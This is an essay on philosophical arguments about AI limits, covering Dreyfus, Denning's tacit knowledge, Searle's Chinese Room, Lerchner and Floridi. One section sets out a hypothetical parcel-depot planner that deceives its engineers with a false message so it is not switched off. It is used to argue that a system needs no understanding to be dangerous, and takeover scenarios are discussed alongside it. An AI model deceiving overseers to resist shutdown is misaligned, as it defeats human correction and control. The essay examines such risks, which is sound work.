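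Papert argued that introspection is a poor guide to machinery. When we look at a clear blue sky, we see no sign of the separate cells in the retina, so we can't infer from the feeling of grasping a chessboard as a whole how the brain does it, let alone how a machine would have to. Papert also thought Dreyfus tended to consider one obvious method, see that it would fail, and declare the task impossible. Draughts players seem to rely on intuition as much as chess players do, yet Arthur Samuel had written a strong draughts program with a fairly simple method. Dreyfus also judged all digital computers by the "puny machines" of their first decade, without asking what a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do.

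Papert answered the racing example too, arguing that a program that leaves out some facts will sometimes do worse than an intelligent person, but so will any other person. The objection works only against a machine that is supposed never to miss anything, which is a superhuman standard.

Dreyfus and Papert each told the story of the chess game to his own advantage. In 1965 Dreyfus wrote that "no chess program can play even amateur chess". Papert arranged for him to play a program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, and the program won easily. By Papert's account, the game took place while Dreyfus's next paper was in press, which would put it no later than September 1967, when that paper came out. SIGART, a newsletter for AI researchers, printed the moves with Dreyfus's 1965 sentence as the only comment. Dreyfus protested that he had been describing the programs of the time and had made no prediction.

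Dreyfus was right about the sentence. But he had also written that computers could play games like chess only to a small extent, and that they seemed near their limit. Papert asked whether Greenblatt's program counted as a significant advance. If it did, Dreyfus had put the limit in the wrong place. If only a world champion would count, most people couldn't pass the limit either, so it was no reason to think machines couldn't match ordinary human ability. Dreyfus's defeat is little evidence about tacit knowledge, but Papert's objection to his claim about how far computers could go is fair.

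### Which predictions held

Simon's deadline passed in 1967 without a computer chess champion or an important new theorem by a machine. He did better on psychology. Dreyfus conceded in 1972 that many researchers in that field had begun to pose their problems in terms of computers. For the 1979 edition of his book, Dreyfus added an introduction on the programs of the 1970s, many of which worked only in miniature worlds such as a table of toy blocks. When he republished the book in 1992 as *What Computers Still Can't Do*, he regarded it as the history of a failed research programme. Most of the field had come to agree with him that hand-written rules and facts would not produce general intelligence. But he acknowledged in the new introduction that nobody had proved this kind of AI impossible.

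His claims about computers themselves have fared much worse. In 1965, Dreyfus divided intelligent activities into four areas and called one of them totally intractable for digital computers. It included translating natural language in context, solving riddles and recognising varied and distorted patterns. In his table, he wrote "None" for the kind of program that could do these things, and he argued that a machine that could do them would have to be something other than a digital computer. Digital computers now translate, answer riddles and recognise faces, though they don't use the kind of rules he was attacking.

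### Systems that learn from examples

Researchers had pursued another approach to AI from the start. Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart contrast the school of Newell and Simon, which relied on logic and took problem solving as its model of intelligence, with a school that simulated networks of neurons, relied on statistics and took learning as its model. Almost all the leading AI systems of the 2020s descend from the second school.

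Suppose a network must tell a handwritten 7 from a 1. We turn each image into a grid of numbers for how dark each spot is. The network multiplies these numbers by adjustable weights and adds up the results. We read a positive total as a 7 and a negative total as a 1. Whenever the answer is wrong, a training program shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After thousands of images the network is usually right, even on handwriting that was not in the training images. Larger networks do this in many layers, with billions of weights.

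The computer follows explicit rules throughout, but only for multiplying, adding and adjusting weights. Nobody has given it a rule for what makes something a 7, and its programmers may be unable to find one by looking at the weights. A network can also learn to judge chess positions without a definition of danger. AlphaZero, a program the AI company DeepMind announced in 2017, started with only the rules of the game and reached a superhuman standard by playing against itself.

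Dreyfus noted in 1972 that a computer could simulate a network of neurons, and that the resulting program would not be the kind of heuristic program he was criticising. He also wrote that there was no reason in principle why people couldn't build an artificial agent with a body, if its components were sufficiently like ours. His argument that not all knowledge can be put into rules therefore doesn't apply to a system that gets its knowledge in another way.

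Dreyfus raised a separate objection to networks in the 1992 introduction. Any set of examples fits countless generalisations, and a network may pick one that no person would. He thought a network might require a body, needs and emotions like ours to generalise as we do. This is a good reason to expect networks to make strange mistakes. But a machine that generalises differently from people could still outperform them at many tasks, and only testing can show which ones.

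### Denning's argument from representation

The computer scientist Peter Denning nevertheless thinks that tacit knowledge puts human-level AGI out of reach, even for learning systems. His book *Turing's Mistake* (2026) blames Turing for the beliefs that intelligence can exist without a body and that an imitation game can confirm its presence. The publisher, Taylor & Francis, outlined the argument in *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, which quotes Denning at length.

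Denning lists five kinds of tacit knowledge that machines cannot acquire: common sense, our daily dealings with other people and our surroundings, feelings and perceptions, skills of performance, and social and historical culture. What keeps them out is the "representation problem". In steps, his argument is roughly this:

1. A computer can work only on data and instructions that have a physical form it can recognise and process.
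2. People cannot express their tacit knowledge in words or other symbols.
3. So nobody can encode tacit knowledge for a computer.
4. Human-level intelligence depends on tacit knowledge.
5. So no computer will reach human-level intelligence.

Denning's main evidence about common sense is Cyc, a project that Douglas Lenat started in the 1980s to build a database of everyday facts. After 40 years it had 25 million entries, which he says was still not enough to turn expert systems into real experts. For skills, he gives the example of a virtuoso violinist who cannot describe to a pupil how to play beautifully.

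Cyc is strong evidence for the second step, and Dreyfus would have expected the result. The third step doesn't follow from the second, because a description is only one way to encode something. A recording encodes how the violinist sounds, and sensors on her arms could encode how she moves, although neither puts her skill into words. A learning system could use such data, along with feedback on its own attempts. Pupils don't get a full description from their teachers either, but some become virtuosos by listening, practising and accepting correction.

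Denning could answer that a pupil has a human body and a robot doesn't. He says a robot that imitated skilled players could not grasp how a musician feels while playing, or how the audience feels. That may well be true, but a machine might play superbly without feeling anything. Anyone who denies this needs to explain why playing that well requires feeling, and the representation problem doesn't explain it.

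The reply that machines can learn tacit knowledge is stronger for some of Denning's five kinds than for others. Common sense and culture leave many traces in what people write, so a language model can pick up a good deal of both from text without anyone listing the facts. Physical skills leave far fewer, and a machine would need other data or practice of its own to learn them. A model can learn from text how people behave when they are hurt, but perhaps not what being hurt is like. Denning also holds that language models only manipulate words and cannot know what the words mean, which is close to John Searle's argument about meaning.

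It is not quite clear how strong a denial Denning intends. The announcement's headline says only that human-level AI "may" be forever out of reach. The book's description at the bookseller Schweitzer Online says that tacit knowledge "can never be known by machines", but also that those who seek AGI merely have "a long wait ahead". Denning also admits that how people hold tacit knowledge is largely a mystery, and that we have no idea what to measure in the body to find it. That gives us reason to doubt that anyone will soon copy it deliberately, but little reason to think that a machine could never have it, especially if a human body, which is a physical thing, already does.

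### A machine intelligence of its own

Denning accepts that neural networks will form a kind of "machine tacit knowledge", which people won't be able to read any more than machines can read ours. If so, a computer can have know-how that nobody can state. His case must then rest on the claims that human know-how differs from the machine kind and that human-level performance requires the human kind.

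Denning expects networks of AI agents to develop an intelligence of their own that falls short of human general intelligence but can still cause severe problems. In *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, he calls this a greater threat than a takeover by superintelligent machines. A machine that can't pick up what people leave unsaid may misread their instructions, so he thinks reliable alignment with human intentions may be impossible.

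But the argument from tacit knowledge gives him no grounds for saying that machine intelligence will stay below ours overall. At most it shows that machines will do badly wherever success depends on human know-how that they can't learn, such as judging when a joke would be cruel. That gap would keep a machine from meeting Good's definition, but it wouldn't necessarily stop the machine from designing better machines than people can.

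## The argument from meaning: Searle's Chinese Room, 1980 to 2026

Denning's point that language models only manipulate words goes back to John Searle, a philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle imagined someone who understands no Chinese but answers questions in it perfectly by following rules. He concluded that no computer understands anything merely because it runs the right program.

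Searle attacked what he called "strong AI", the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind and that its program explains how human minds work. He did not object to "weak AI", the view that the computer is a tool for studying the mind.

### The person in the room

Searle's example was a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. If we ask people whether he ate the hamburger, they will probably say no, even though that isn't in the story, because they know how people behave in restaurants. Schank's program could give the same answer because it had a stored description of what usually happens in restaurants. Supporters of strong AI claimed that the program understood the story.

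To test this claim, Searle imagined doing the computer's job himself:

1. He sits in a locked room with a batch of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese, so the characters are only shapes to him.
2. Someone passes in a second batch, with rules in English for matching its characters to those in the first. The rules pick out characters by shape alone.
3. A third batch arrives, with more rules, which tell him what characters to pass back.
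4. Without his knowing it, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call the rules a program, and what he passes back answers.
5. He gets so good at following the rules, and the programmers get so good at writing them, that nobody outside can tell his answers from those of a native speaker.

He might follow a rule to pass back a shape like a ladder whenever a shape like a tent follows a shape like a fork. He could obey it for years without learning that the tent meant "hamburger". If the people outside also gave him stories in English, he would answer questions about them equally well, but he would know what those stories were about. Searle argued that since he had done everything the computer does with the Chinese stories and understood none of them, the computer doesn't understand them either.

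We can set out the argument like this:

1. Programs are syntactic: they handle symbols by their form.
2. Minds have meanings. A thought about a hamburger is about something, a feature that philosophers call intentionality.
3. Syntax is not enough, by itself, for meaning.
4. So running a program is not enough, by itself, for having a mind.

The room is meant to support step 3, because the person in it has all the syntax and still doesn't know what the symbols mean.

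Searle believed that machines can think, because he regarded the brain as a machine. He thought people might build another thinking machine if it had the brain's power to cause mental states. It might not need the same chemistry, a question he compared to whether photosynthesis could happen without chlorophyll. When the biologist John Maynard Smith said Searle believed computers can't be conscious because they are made of transistors, Searle denied it in a letter to The New York Review of Books. So even if his argument is sound, it rules out only one way of making artificial minds.

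### The systems, robot and brain simulator replies

According to the systems reply, the person is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stores of characters, and the system as a whole understands Chinese. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rules and the characters, do all the work in his head, and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

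This answer assumes that nothing inside a person can understand what the person doesn't, but a part can have a property that the whole lacks. A laptop that runs Linux can run Windows in a virtual machine, and Windows may crash while Linux keeps running. In the same way, someone who has memorised the rules might contain a second system with its own abilities. Searle replied that the two systems would be nothing alike. The English one knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one only has rules for which squiggle follows which. He also thought that if the right inputs and outputs were enough for understanding, we would have to say that the stomach understands things, since we can describe digestion as information processing.

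The comparison with the stomach is rather weak, because no stomach answers questions about stories. But Searle is right that the systems reply does not show that the second system understands anything. It shows only that the person's ignorance doesn't settle whether the system understands.

Scale is also a problem. A language model with 100 billion weights does roughly 200 billion multiplications and additions to produce each word or part of a word. At one operation a second, a person would need more than 6,000 years for each one. Slowness doesn't make a calculation any less syntactic, so this doesn't refute step 3. But it seems obvious that nothing in the room understands because we picture a man with a book and some slips of paper, and that picture may be a poor guide to a process of this size.

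Supporters of the robot reply imagine the computer inside a robot with a camera, arms and legs, so that its symbols are connected to the things they stand for. Searle answered that this concedes that handling symbols alone is not enough for understanding. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the characters he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he passes out move the legs, but he doesn't know this and understands no more than before. As with the systems reply, though, the claim is that the robot understands, so Searle's own lack of understanding does not refute it.

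The brain simulator reply concerns a program that reproduces every neuron firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker reading a story. Its proponents argue that if the speaker understands the story, the program must too. Searle replaced the program with a man turning valves in a set of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. The right Chinese answers come out, but Searle thought it absurd that the man and the pipes together understood Chinese. In his view, the simulation copies the pattern of firings but not the brain's power to produce mental states. But he could not say what gives the brain this power, so he had no independent way to show that the pattern lacks it.

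Searle admitted that if a robot with a simulated brain behaved just like a person, we would find it irresistible to credit it with a mind. He thought we should stop doing so once we learned that a formal program explained its behaviour. Critics asked how he knew that other people understood Chinese, if not by their behaviour. He answered that he was asking what understanding is, not how we detect it.

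The dispute has changed little. Searle accused defenders of the systems reply of assuming that the system understands, and they can accuse him of assuming the opposite. The roboticist Moravec (1999), in *Letter re. John Searle's review of Ray Kurzweil, April 8, 1999*, saw it as a clash between the intuitions of traditional philosophers and those of newer sciences of mind. Better AI systems won't resolve it, because Searle already supposed that the room's answers are perfect. Writers still rely on the argument. After Searle died in September 2025, Quillette's *Do Androids Dream?* (2025) used it to explain how human thought differs from AI computation.

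### Searle's case against Bostrom

Searle discussed superintelligence in "What Your Computer Can't Know", his October 2014 review in The New York Review of Books of Floridi's *The 4th Revolution* and *Superintelligence* by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Only Bostrom's book warned that machines far more intelligent than people might destroy humanity. Floridi protested that he had never believed digital systems could think.

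In the essay, Searle distinguishes what is observer-independent from what is observer-relative. The metal in a coin would exist whatever people thought about it, but it is money only because people treat it as money. He thought consciousness was observer-independent, like the metal, and computation was observer-relative, like the money. COVE's *John R. Searle, "What Your Computer Can't Know" (2014)* highlights the example of a computer that adds 2 and 2 and prints 4, a result that means nothing until a person interprets it. In his reply to Floridi's letter in The New York Review of Books, Searle said that all the information in books, computers and temperature gauges also depends on conscious minds.

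His case against Bostrom then goes roughly as follows:

1. A computer is not conscious, and it has beliefs or goals only in the sense that people describe it that way.
2. Without consciousness, there are no real beliefs, desires or motives.
3. The danger Bostrom describes is that machines will set out to destroy us because of their own beliefs and desires.
4. So that danger is not real.

Searle accepted that people could program robots to kill every human in sight. In *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, Levine takes him to mean that computers, like fire and nuclear reactions, threaten us only when people misuse them.

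He also anticipated the objection that behaviour might be all that matters. He agreed that behaviour is enough for flying an aeroplane or winning at chess. But he argued that if we are afraid of a *malicious* superintelligence, the malice has to be real, and that requires consciousness.

Step 3 fails because Bostrom's argument does not depend on malice. *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) explains this in a reply from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. Bostrom was mainly worried about a machine that is very good at planning and at working out how the world behaves, and that comes to treat people as resources or competitors because the plans that score best do so. He left open whether a superintelligence would be conscious. Unlike Searle, he thought a machine could have true intentionality, but he did not assume it.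 The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom MIRI quotes, said the concern was "simply the ability to make high-quality decisions".

Searle also wrote that such machines would have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency", but he was using these words in a strict sense. When Almond (2009), in *John Searle*, asked him whether a computer could think, he said that it depended on what the words meant, and he took "thinking" to mean conscious thought. A machine without intelligence in this sense could still be highly intelligent in Good's sense.

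### A planner that understands nothing

Suppose a program runs a parcel depot and scores one point for each parcel sorted by midnight, ten hours away. It lists possible plans, uses a model of the depot to predict how many parcels each plan would get sorted, and carries out the one with the highest number. It can sort 1,000 parcels an hour, but engineers intend to switch it off for repairs after six hours.

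If the program keeps sorting, the predicted total is 6,000. If it spends the first hour sending the engineers a message that head office has cancelled the repairs, and the remaining nine hours sorting, the predicted total is 9,000. It therefore sends the message. Nobody told it to avoid being switched off, and we don't need to say that it wants to survive. Russell argues more generally that a sufficiently capable system will tend to keep itself running and acquire resources because these help it with its assigned task.

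Searle could run this program by hand. He would receive the plans as rows of Chinese characters, follow the rules to look up a number for each row, and pass out the row with the highest number. He would not know about the parcels or the engineers, but the engineers would still get the false message.

If Searle is right, the program doesn't want the parcels sorted, doesn't believe that repairs are due and doesn't intend to deceive anyone. But his argument gives us no reason to expect the program to send a different message, or the engineers to switch it off on time. The case also doesn't fit the idea that computers are dangerous only when people misuse them. The owners only wanted their parcels sorted and didn't choose the program's plan, though they may be to blame for giving it a careless goal.

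The example assumes that the program can predict how the engineers will respond. Predicting the world at large is far harder, and perhaps no program will ever do it well enough to threaten humanity. But Searle would need another argument to show this, because in the Chinese Room he supposes that a program without any understanding performs as well as a person.

The mathematician Olle Häggström finds the same weakness while accepting Searle's claims about minds for the sake of argument. In *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?*, he uses the term "z-desire" for anything in a machine that functions as a desire but isn't felt. A chess program that learns by playing against itself may come to rate positions highly when both its rooks are on the c-file, and so keep moving them there, although no programmer told it to. Its opponent has to deal with the rooks even though the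 program has only a z-desire to put them there. Häggström sees no reason why a superintelligent machine couldn't form a z-desire to wipe out humanity in a similar way.

Elsewhere in the review, Searle wrote that for anyone building an artificial brain, inner processes matter and behaviour produced by the wrong processes is irrelevant. Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, thinks this is backwards, because the danger of AI lies in its behaviour. Searle's advice is reasonable for creating a mind, but it is little help in predicting what a machine will do.

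The British computer scientist Mark Bishop tries to use the Chinese Room to show that there is a limit on what machines can achieve. In *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*, he combines it with Penrose's argument and one of his own against machine consciousness. He concludes that a person working with an AI system will always be more powerful than the system alone, a difference he calls the "humanity gap", and that the singularity will therefore never come. He also applies Searle's argument to neural networks that learn to recognise cats in pictures, and notes that a change too small for people to see can make such a network misclassify an image.

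Those errors are evidence about performance, but they aren't part of the Chinese Room argument, in which the room's answers contain no errors. If computers lack only consciousness and understanding in Searle's sense, it doesn't follow that a person will always have something useful to add. Of Bishop's three arguments, only Penrose's is about a task that computers supposedly can't do, and it has the difficulties described earlier.

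Bishop thinks machines can be dangerous without understanding. He worries about autonomous weapons, partly because systems that react to one another can escalate quickly. In April 2011, two pricing programs on Amazon kept raising their prices in response to each other until a book about flies cost $23,698,655.93.

### The abstraction fallacy

Alexander Lerchner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, makes a newer argument for a conclusion like Searle's. In *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026), he argues that no computation, however large or complex, can produce consciousness. He states that the findings do not reflect his employer's views (PPC Land, *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious*, 2026).

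Lerchner begins with what it means for a physical device to carry out a computation. The device passes from one physical state, p, to another, p′, and the computation passes from one abstract state, A, to another, A′. The device carries out the computation if a mapping f matches these states, so that f(p) = A and f(p′) = A′. He then asks where the mapping comes from.

What an electronic component computes can depend on how we read its voltages. Suppose a component's output is high only when both its inputs are high. If we read high as 1 and low as 0, it computes AND, because the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1. If we read low as 1 and high as 0, it computes OR, because the output is 1 when at least one input is 1. Nothing about the voltages determines which reading is correct. Lerchner's own example is a sequence of voltages that could stand for a melody, the same melody backwards,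 or a stream of stock prices.

He concludes that somebody, whom he calls the "mapmaker", has to divide the continuous physical states into symbols and assign them meanings. He argues that the mapmaker must already have experiences, because concepts such as "red" come from experiencing red things. In his view, consciousness therefore has to come before computation, and trying to get consciousness out of computation reverses the order.

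Lerchner contrasts his approach with Searle's, which he thinks relies on our intuition that something is missing from the room. But his mapmaker closely resembles the observer in Searle's later work. As Preston explains, Searle had also argued that syntax is not intrinsic to physics, because something is a symbol only relative to somebody who treats it as one.

A defender of machine consciousness can accept that we choose the labels but deny that they matter. The component does the same thing with its voltages whether we call it AND or OR. If consciousness depends on which physical events cause which others, a computer has that causal organisation whether or not anyone labels its parts. Chalmers has argued for this kind of view by imagining surgeons replacing a person's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to signals in the same way. The person's behaviour never changes, and Chalmers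 finds it implausible that their consciousness would gradually fade.

Lerchner answers that a neuron is a living cell with its own metabolism and hormonal links, so a chip that copies only its signals leaves out the physical basis of experience. He compares it to a mechanical heart, which pumps blood but doesn't release hormones as a real heart does. This would be a good answer if we knew that experience depended on a cell's metabolism, but we don't, so he is relying on a theory about what consciousness requires, even though he says his argument doesn't need a complete one.

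Lerchner's *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026) attracted several critics. A notice of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum links to Lerchner's reply to two recurring objections, which were also raised in a post by Shelly Albaum. In *Computation Enables Action*, a critic on the forum LessWrong praises some of the paper's concepts but finds it absurd to call machine consciousness impossible, arguing that there is nothing magical about biological brains.

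Like Searle, Lerchner allows that an artificial system could be conscious if it had the right physical make-up. He sets no limit on what an unconscious system could do, and he expects highly capable AGI, which he calls a "non-sentient tool".

Searle compares simulating a brain to simulating photosynthesis. A computer that simulates photosynthesis makes no glucose, and he thinks that one simulating a brain likewise produces no experience. But a computer that simulates an engineer designing a turbine produces a design that somebody can build. Intellectual work often consists of producing things such as designs, proofs and plans, and a simulation that produces them has done that work whether or not it has any experience.

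Lerchner hopes his argument will let people who work on AI safety stop worrying about machine welfare and concentrate on the risk of mistaking machines for conscious beings. The engineers at the parcel depot would have a different problem, even if none of them thought the program was conscious.

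## Floridi's two churches, 2015 to 2026

Floridi coined the word "AItheist" a few months after John Searle accused him of believing that computers can think. Searle made the accusation in his October 2014 review of Floridi's book *The 4th Revolution*, and did not change his mind after Floridi wrote a letter of protest. In the spring of 2015, Floridi described the debate about AI as a quarrel between two churches, the Singularitarians and the AItheists, and placed himself outside both. He has since retold the story with changes that affect who belongs to which church.

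### The quarrel with Searle

*The 4th Revolution* is about how technology changes our view of ourselves. Copernicus showed that we are not at the centre of the universe, Darwin removed us from the centre of the living world, and Freud cast doubt on our rationality. Floridi argues that since Turing we have also had to share the world of information with machines that do more and more tasks better than we do.

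According to Floridi, Searle took him for someone who believed in true AI and thought that reality is intrinsically made of information. Floridi denied both charges and said he agreed with much of Searle's AItheism. He thought Searle had confused being better at a task with being better at thinking, a mistake the BBC also made in a two-minute animation about the fourth revolution. Floridi illustrates the difference with a dishwasher, which cleans plates but doesn't do it the way a person at a sink does.

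Floridi and Searle agreed that computers have no minds, but Floridi was annoyed that Searle had ignored most of the book's subject, including privacy, friendship on social media and the use of huge datasets in science. Floridi thought that people who react against talk of a singularity end up seeing computers as electric typewriters, unworthy of a philosopher's attention. This is a reasonable complaint about a book review, but neglecting these subjects doesn't make Searle wrong about whether computers think.

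### The three dogmas of Singularitarianism

In the 2015 version, Singularitarians hold three dogmas:

1. People are likely to create some form of artificial superintelligence in the foreseeable future.
2. There is a major risk that it will dominate humanity.
3. The present generation has a primary responsibility to make sure that it either never arrives or is benign.

Floridi sees all the elements of a religion here: a fight between good and evil, an approaching apocalypse, a promise of salvation, and an appeal to fear and ignorance.

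Floridi wasn't the first to make this comparison. In *Belief in the Singularity Is Fideistic* (2012), Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello compared belief in the singularity with belief in miracles. They found that neither rational argument nor empirical evidence supported it, and called the believers fideists, people who believe on faith alone. But they did not conclude that the singularity won't happen. A belief held for bad reasons may still be true, so Floridi's religious comparison can't show whether the singularity will happen either.

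He also calls Singularitarianism irrefutable, and says its followers prefer dates that are close enough to worry about but too distant for anyone to prove them wrong. Yet he quotes several predictions that anyone can check. Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, said in July 2013 that many people in AI thought a computer was within five years of passing the Turing test. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who popularised the idea of the singularity, predicted true AI by 2029. Floridi jokes that Kurzweil, who was born in 1948, picked a date after his own eightieth birthday. Schmidt said five years, Turing fifty and Hawking a hundred, so Floridi suspects that the future of AI would look different if we had evolved with six fingers. It's fair to distrust round numbers, but anyone can check a forecast once its date has passed, however the forecaster chose that date.

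A person can also accept some of the dogmas and reject others. An optimist may expect superintelligence but deny that it would dominate anyone. Alexander Lerchner, who argues that no computation can produce consciousness, still expects highly capable AGI. Since Floridi treats AGI and true AI as the same thing, it is unclear which church Lerchner belongs to.

### Conditionals, possibilities and a teapot

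Some Singularitarians say that if a superintelligence appeared, we would be in deep trouble. Floridi agrees, but adds that we would be in even deeper trouble if the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse appeared. The Singularitarians' claim can be true even if a superintelligence is extremely unlikely to appear.

But by agreeing, Floridi gives up Searle's argument that a superintelligence would have no real motives and so would not turn against us. Floridi grants the danger, and in 2022 he thought Hawking had understated it by saying only that full AI "could" end the human race. That leaves the probability of superintelligence to argue about, and it doesn't need to be high for the danger to matter.

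Other Singularitarians point out that superintelligence *could* develop. Floridi answers that this is true only in the sense that the idea involves no contradiction. In 2022 he added an analogy from Bertrand Russell, who imagined someone claiming that a china teapot orbits the sun between Earth and Mars, too small for any telescope to reveal. Nobody could disprove the claim, but that would be no reason to believe it. Floridi calls the singularity a case of "teapotism", and compares taking it seriously as a precaution to carrying a wooden stake in case of vampires.

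Floridi is right that bare possibility is no reason to worry. But we know of no process that would put a teapot into that orbit, whereas evolution has already produced human intelligence. Floridi asks for something in computer science that would make superintelligence even remotely plausible. Chalmers tries to meet that kind of demand by arguing that we could emulate a brain, and Floridi doesn't discuss this argument in either article.

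He also objects that worrying about the singularity distracts rich societies from real evils. In 2022 he cited UNICEF and World Health Organization figures showing that 2.2 billion people had no safely managed drinking water. This objection depends on the earlier ones, because preparing for superintelligence would not be a distraction if it were both likely and dangerous. If it isn't, the worry is misplaced whether or not people lack safe water.

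### Turkeys and Moore's law

Floridi says Singularitarians turn to mathematics when their other arguments fail, especially to Moore's law. This is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He replies with a joke from The Economist. The average American turkey weighed 13.2 lb in 1929 and over 30 lb in 2014. If the trend continued, turkeys would be as big as people within 150 years and would dwarf the planet within 6,000.

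The arithmetic is correct. The weight grew by a factor of 30 ÷ 13.2, or about 2.27, in 85 years, which is roughly 1% a year. Another 150 years at the same rate would multiply it by about 4.3, to 128 lb. After 6,000 years, a turkey would weigh about thirty times as much as the Earth.

Floridi points out that growth which looks exponential at first often follows an S-shaped, or sigmoid, curve: it slows down and eventually stops. The two measurements of turkeys fit several curves equally well:

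| Assumption | Weight in 1929 | Weight in 2014 | Weight in 2164 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same percentage each year | 13.2 lb | 30 lb | 128 lb |
| The same number of pounds each year | 13.2 lb | 30 lb | 60 lb |
| An S-curve that levels off at 100 lb | 13.2 lb | 30 lb | 73 lb |
| An S-curve that levels off at 40 lb | 13.2 lb | 30 lb | 39 lb |

Nobody can predict the future from a rising trend alone. But the table doesn't help show that growth will stop soon, either. Knowing that a curve levels off somewhere doesn't tell us where, and Floridi would need a reason to think that machine ability levels off below the human level. We can study how much weight a turkey's legs and heart will bear. For computers, Floridi mentions that transistors can only shrink so far before they melt, but that limits the size of the components, not what a machine built from them can do.

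Floridi (2016) makes a better objection in his Financial Times article *Humans have nothing to fear from intelligent machines*. He argues that Moore's law measures computing power, not intelligence. He gives the example of his robot vacuum cleaner, which will clean the floor faster and more cheaply each year but will never book itself a holiday with his credit card.

This is a good reply to anyone who treats transistor counts as a measure of intelligence. It's less persuasive about machines in general, because the vacuum cleaner has only one job. Developers train language models mainly to predict the next word, but with more computing power and data, the models also got better at translating, programming and answering questions. In any case, Good's argument for an intelligence explosion does not rely on Moore's law.

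### AItheism as an overreaction

Floridi thinks AItheists have overreacted to "all this singularity nonsense". In his telling, prophecies about machines irritate them so much that they set out to prove, once and for all, that true AI can't exist. Their argument is the chain described earlier, from computers to Turing machines to syntactic engines without minds. They then conclude, he says, that AI can't cause any problems because it doesn't exist, so we can all relax and enjoy our gadgets.

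One of Floridi's two complaints is that whatever computers supposedly cannot do is "a conveniently movable target". Dreyfus is a fair example, since he said digital computers could not translate in context or recognize distorted patterns.

The other complaint, that disbelievers are complacent, doesn't fit the best-known ones. Searle accepted that people could program robots to kill. Bishop worries about autonomous weapons and Denning about networks of AI agents, and both think machines can be dangerous without understanding anything.

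In 2022, Floridi listed some of the books he had in mind, with titles about what computers can't do. One is *Computers Ltd* (2000) by the computer scientist David Harel, which explains why some mathematical problems can't be solved by any general method and why others would take impossibly long. Those limits don't show that people are any better at the same problems, so Harel's book belongs to a different debate from Dreyfus's and Searle's.

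### From "utterly implausible" to "not now, not never"

Floridi's own view in 2015 was that true AI is "not logically impossible but it is utterly implausible". He repeated this almost word for word in 2022 but changed the surrounding text.

Floridi widened the dogma about the arrival of superintelligence. Singularitarians previously had to think it likely in the foreseeable future. Now they only had to think it "likely or at least not impossible", and only some of them expected it in the foreseeable future. Someone who gives superintelligence a one-in-a-thousand chance of arriving by 2500 meets this condition. So does Floridi, who says in the same article that "impossible" is a logical concept and that true AI is logically possible. He is outside the church only because he rejects the other two dogmas.

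He also made his verdict stronger. In 2015 he had said that humanity, rather than its technology, would remain the problem "for the foreseeable future". In 2022 he criticised experts who "timidly hide" behind phrases such as "not yet". He wrote that if the Terminator were merely not yet possible, we should panic immediately. His own answer was "not now, not never", evidently meaning "not ever", though he qualified it with "to the best of our knowledge".

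Floridi rightly separates the claim that the singularity will never happen from the claim that it is impossible, but "never" needs more support than he gives it. His reasons come down to how little we know about engineering a mind or about our own brains. In 1700, people had no idea how to begin building an aeroplane, and they would have been wrong to conclude that nobody ever would. When a colleague used flight to argue that we should take the singularity seriously, Floridi replied that one could defend the possibility of becoming immortal in the same way. That is a good answer to someone who uses the history of flight to show that true AI is coming, but the history still shows that we can infer little about the distant future from what we don't know today.

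One of his shorter-range forecasts did badly. In *Should we be afraid of AI?* (2016), an essay for the magazine Aeon, Floridi described Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter and removed 16 hours later because users had taught it to praise Hitler. He said it worked "no better than kitchen paper", soaking up whatever people poured on it, and that this was the state of AI. He repeated the story in 2022 and added that things would stay this way "for any realistically foreseeable future". On 30 November of that year, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which can do far more than Tay could, though it may have no more of a mind.

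In both 2015 and 2022, Floridi also quoted Turing's remark that the question whether machines can think is "too meaningless to deserve discussion", and said that this made the whole debate pointless. This is hard to reconcile with his own verdict that true AI is implausible, because if the question is meaningless, so is any answer to it. Turing dismissed the question in order to replace it with one about what machines can do. Good's claims about superintelligence are also about what machines can do, so Turing's remark doesn't refute them.

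### Is Floridi an AItheist?

Floridi first defines AItheists as people who don't believe in true AI. He doesn't believe in it either, so he fits his own definition. He differs from the church he describes only in that he doesn't share its stronger claim, that true AI can be proved impossible.

That difference would matter little in the religious case, because an atheist doesn't have to claim that the idea of God is contradictory. Russell used his teapot to argue that we need not believe in God merely because nobody can disprove God's existence, and Floridi uses it to make the same argument about superintelligence. His position is close to ordinary atheism, while the people he calls AItheists are like atheists who think they can prove that God doesn't exist.

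He also relies on the chain of reasoning he mocks. Less than a year after the 2015 article, he wrote in the Financial Times that Deep Blue and Watson, the IBM computers that won at chess and the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, were both versions of the Turing machine. He added that a Turing machine has no understanding, consciousness or intuitions, and "lacks the intelligence even of a mouse". This is the AItheists' argument without the word "syntactic". In 2022 he wrote, more carefully, that nobody seems able to explain how a conscious, intelligent being could emerge from a Turing machine, but this is still a reason for disbelief based on what computers are.

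Floridi treats Searle as a typical AItheist, but Searle was in one respect less sceptical than Floridi. Searle thought people might build an artificial brain with the same powers as a real one, whereas Floridi's "not now, not never" applies to true AI of any design.

The two churches therefore don't divide people by how strongly they doubt that anyone will build superintelligence. Floridi's quarrel with the AItheists is about tone and priorities. He wants philosophers to study what machines are doing to society instead of trying to prove that machines can't think.

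### Agency without intelligence

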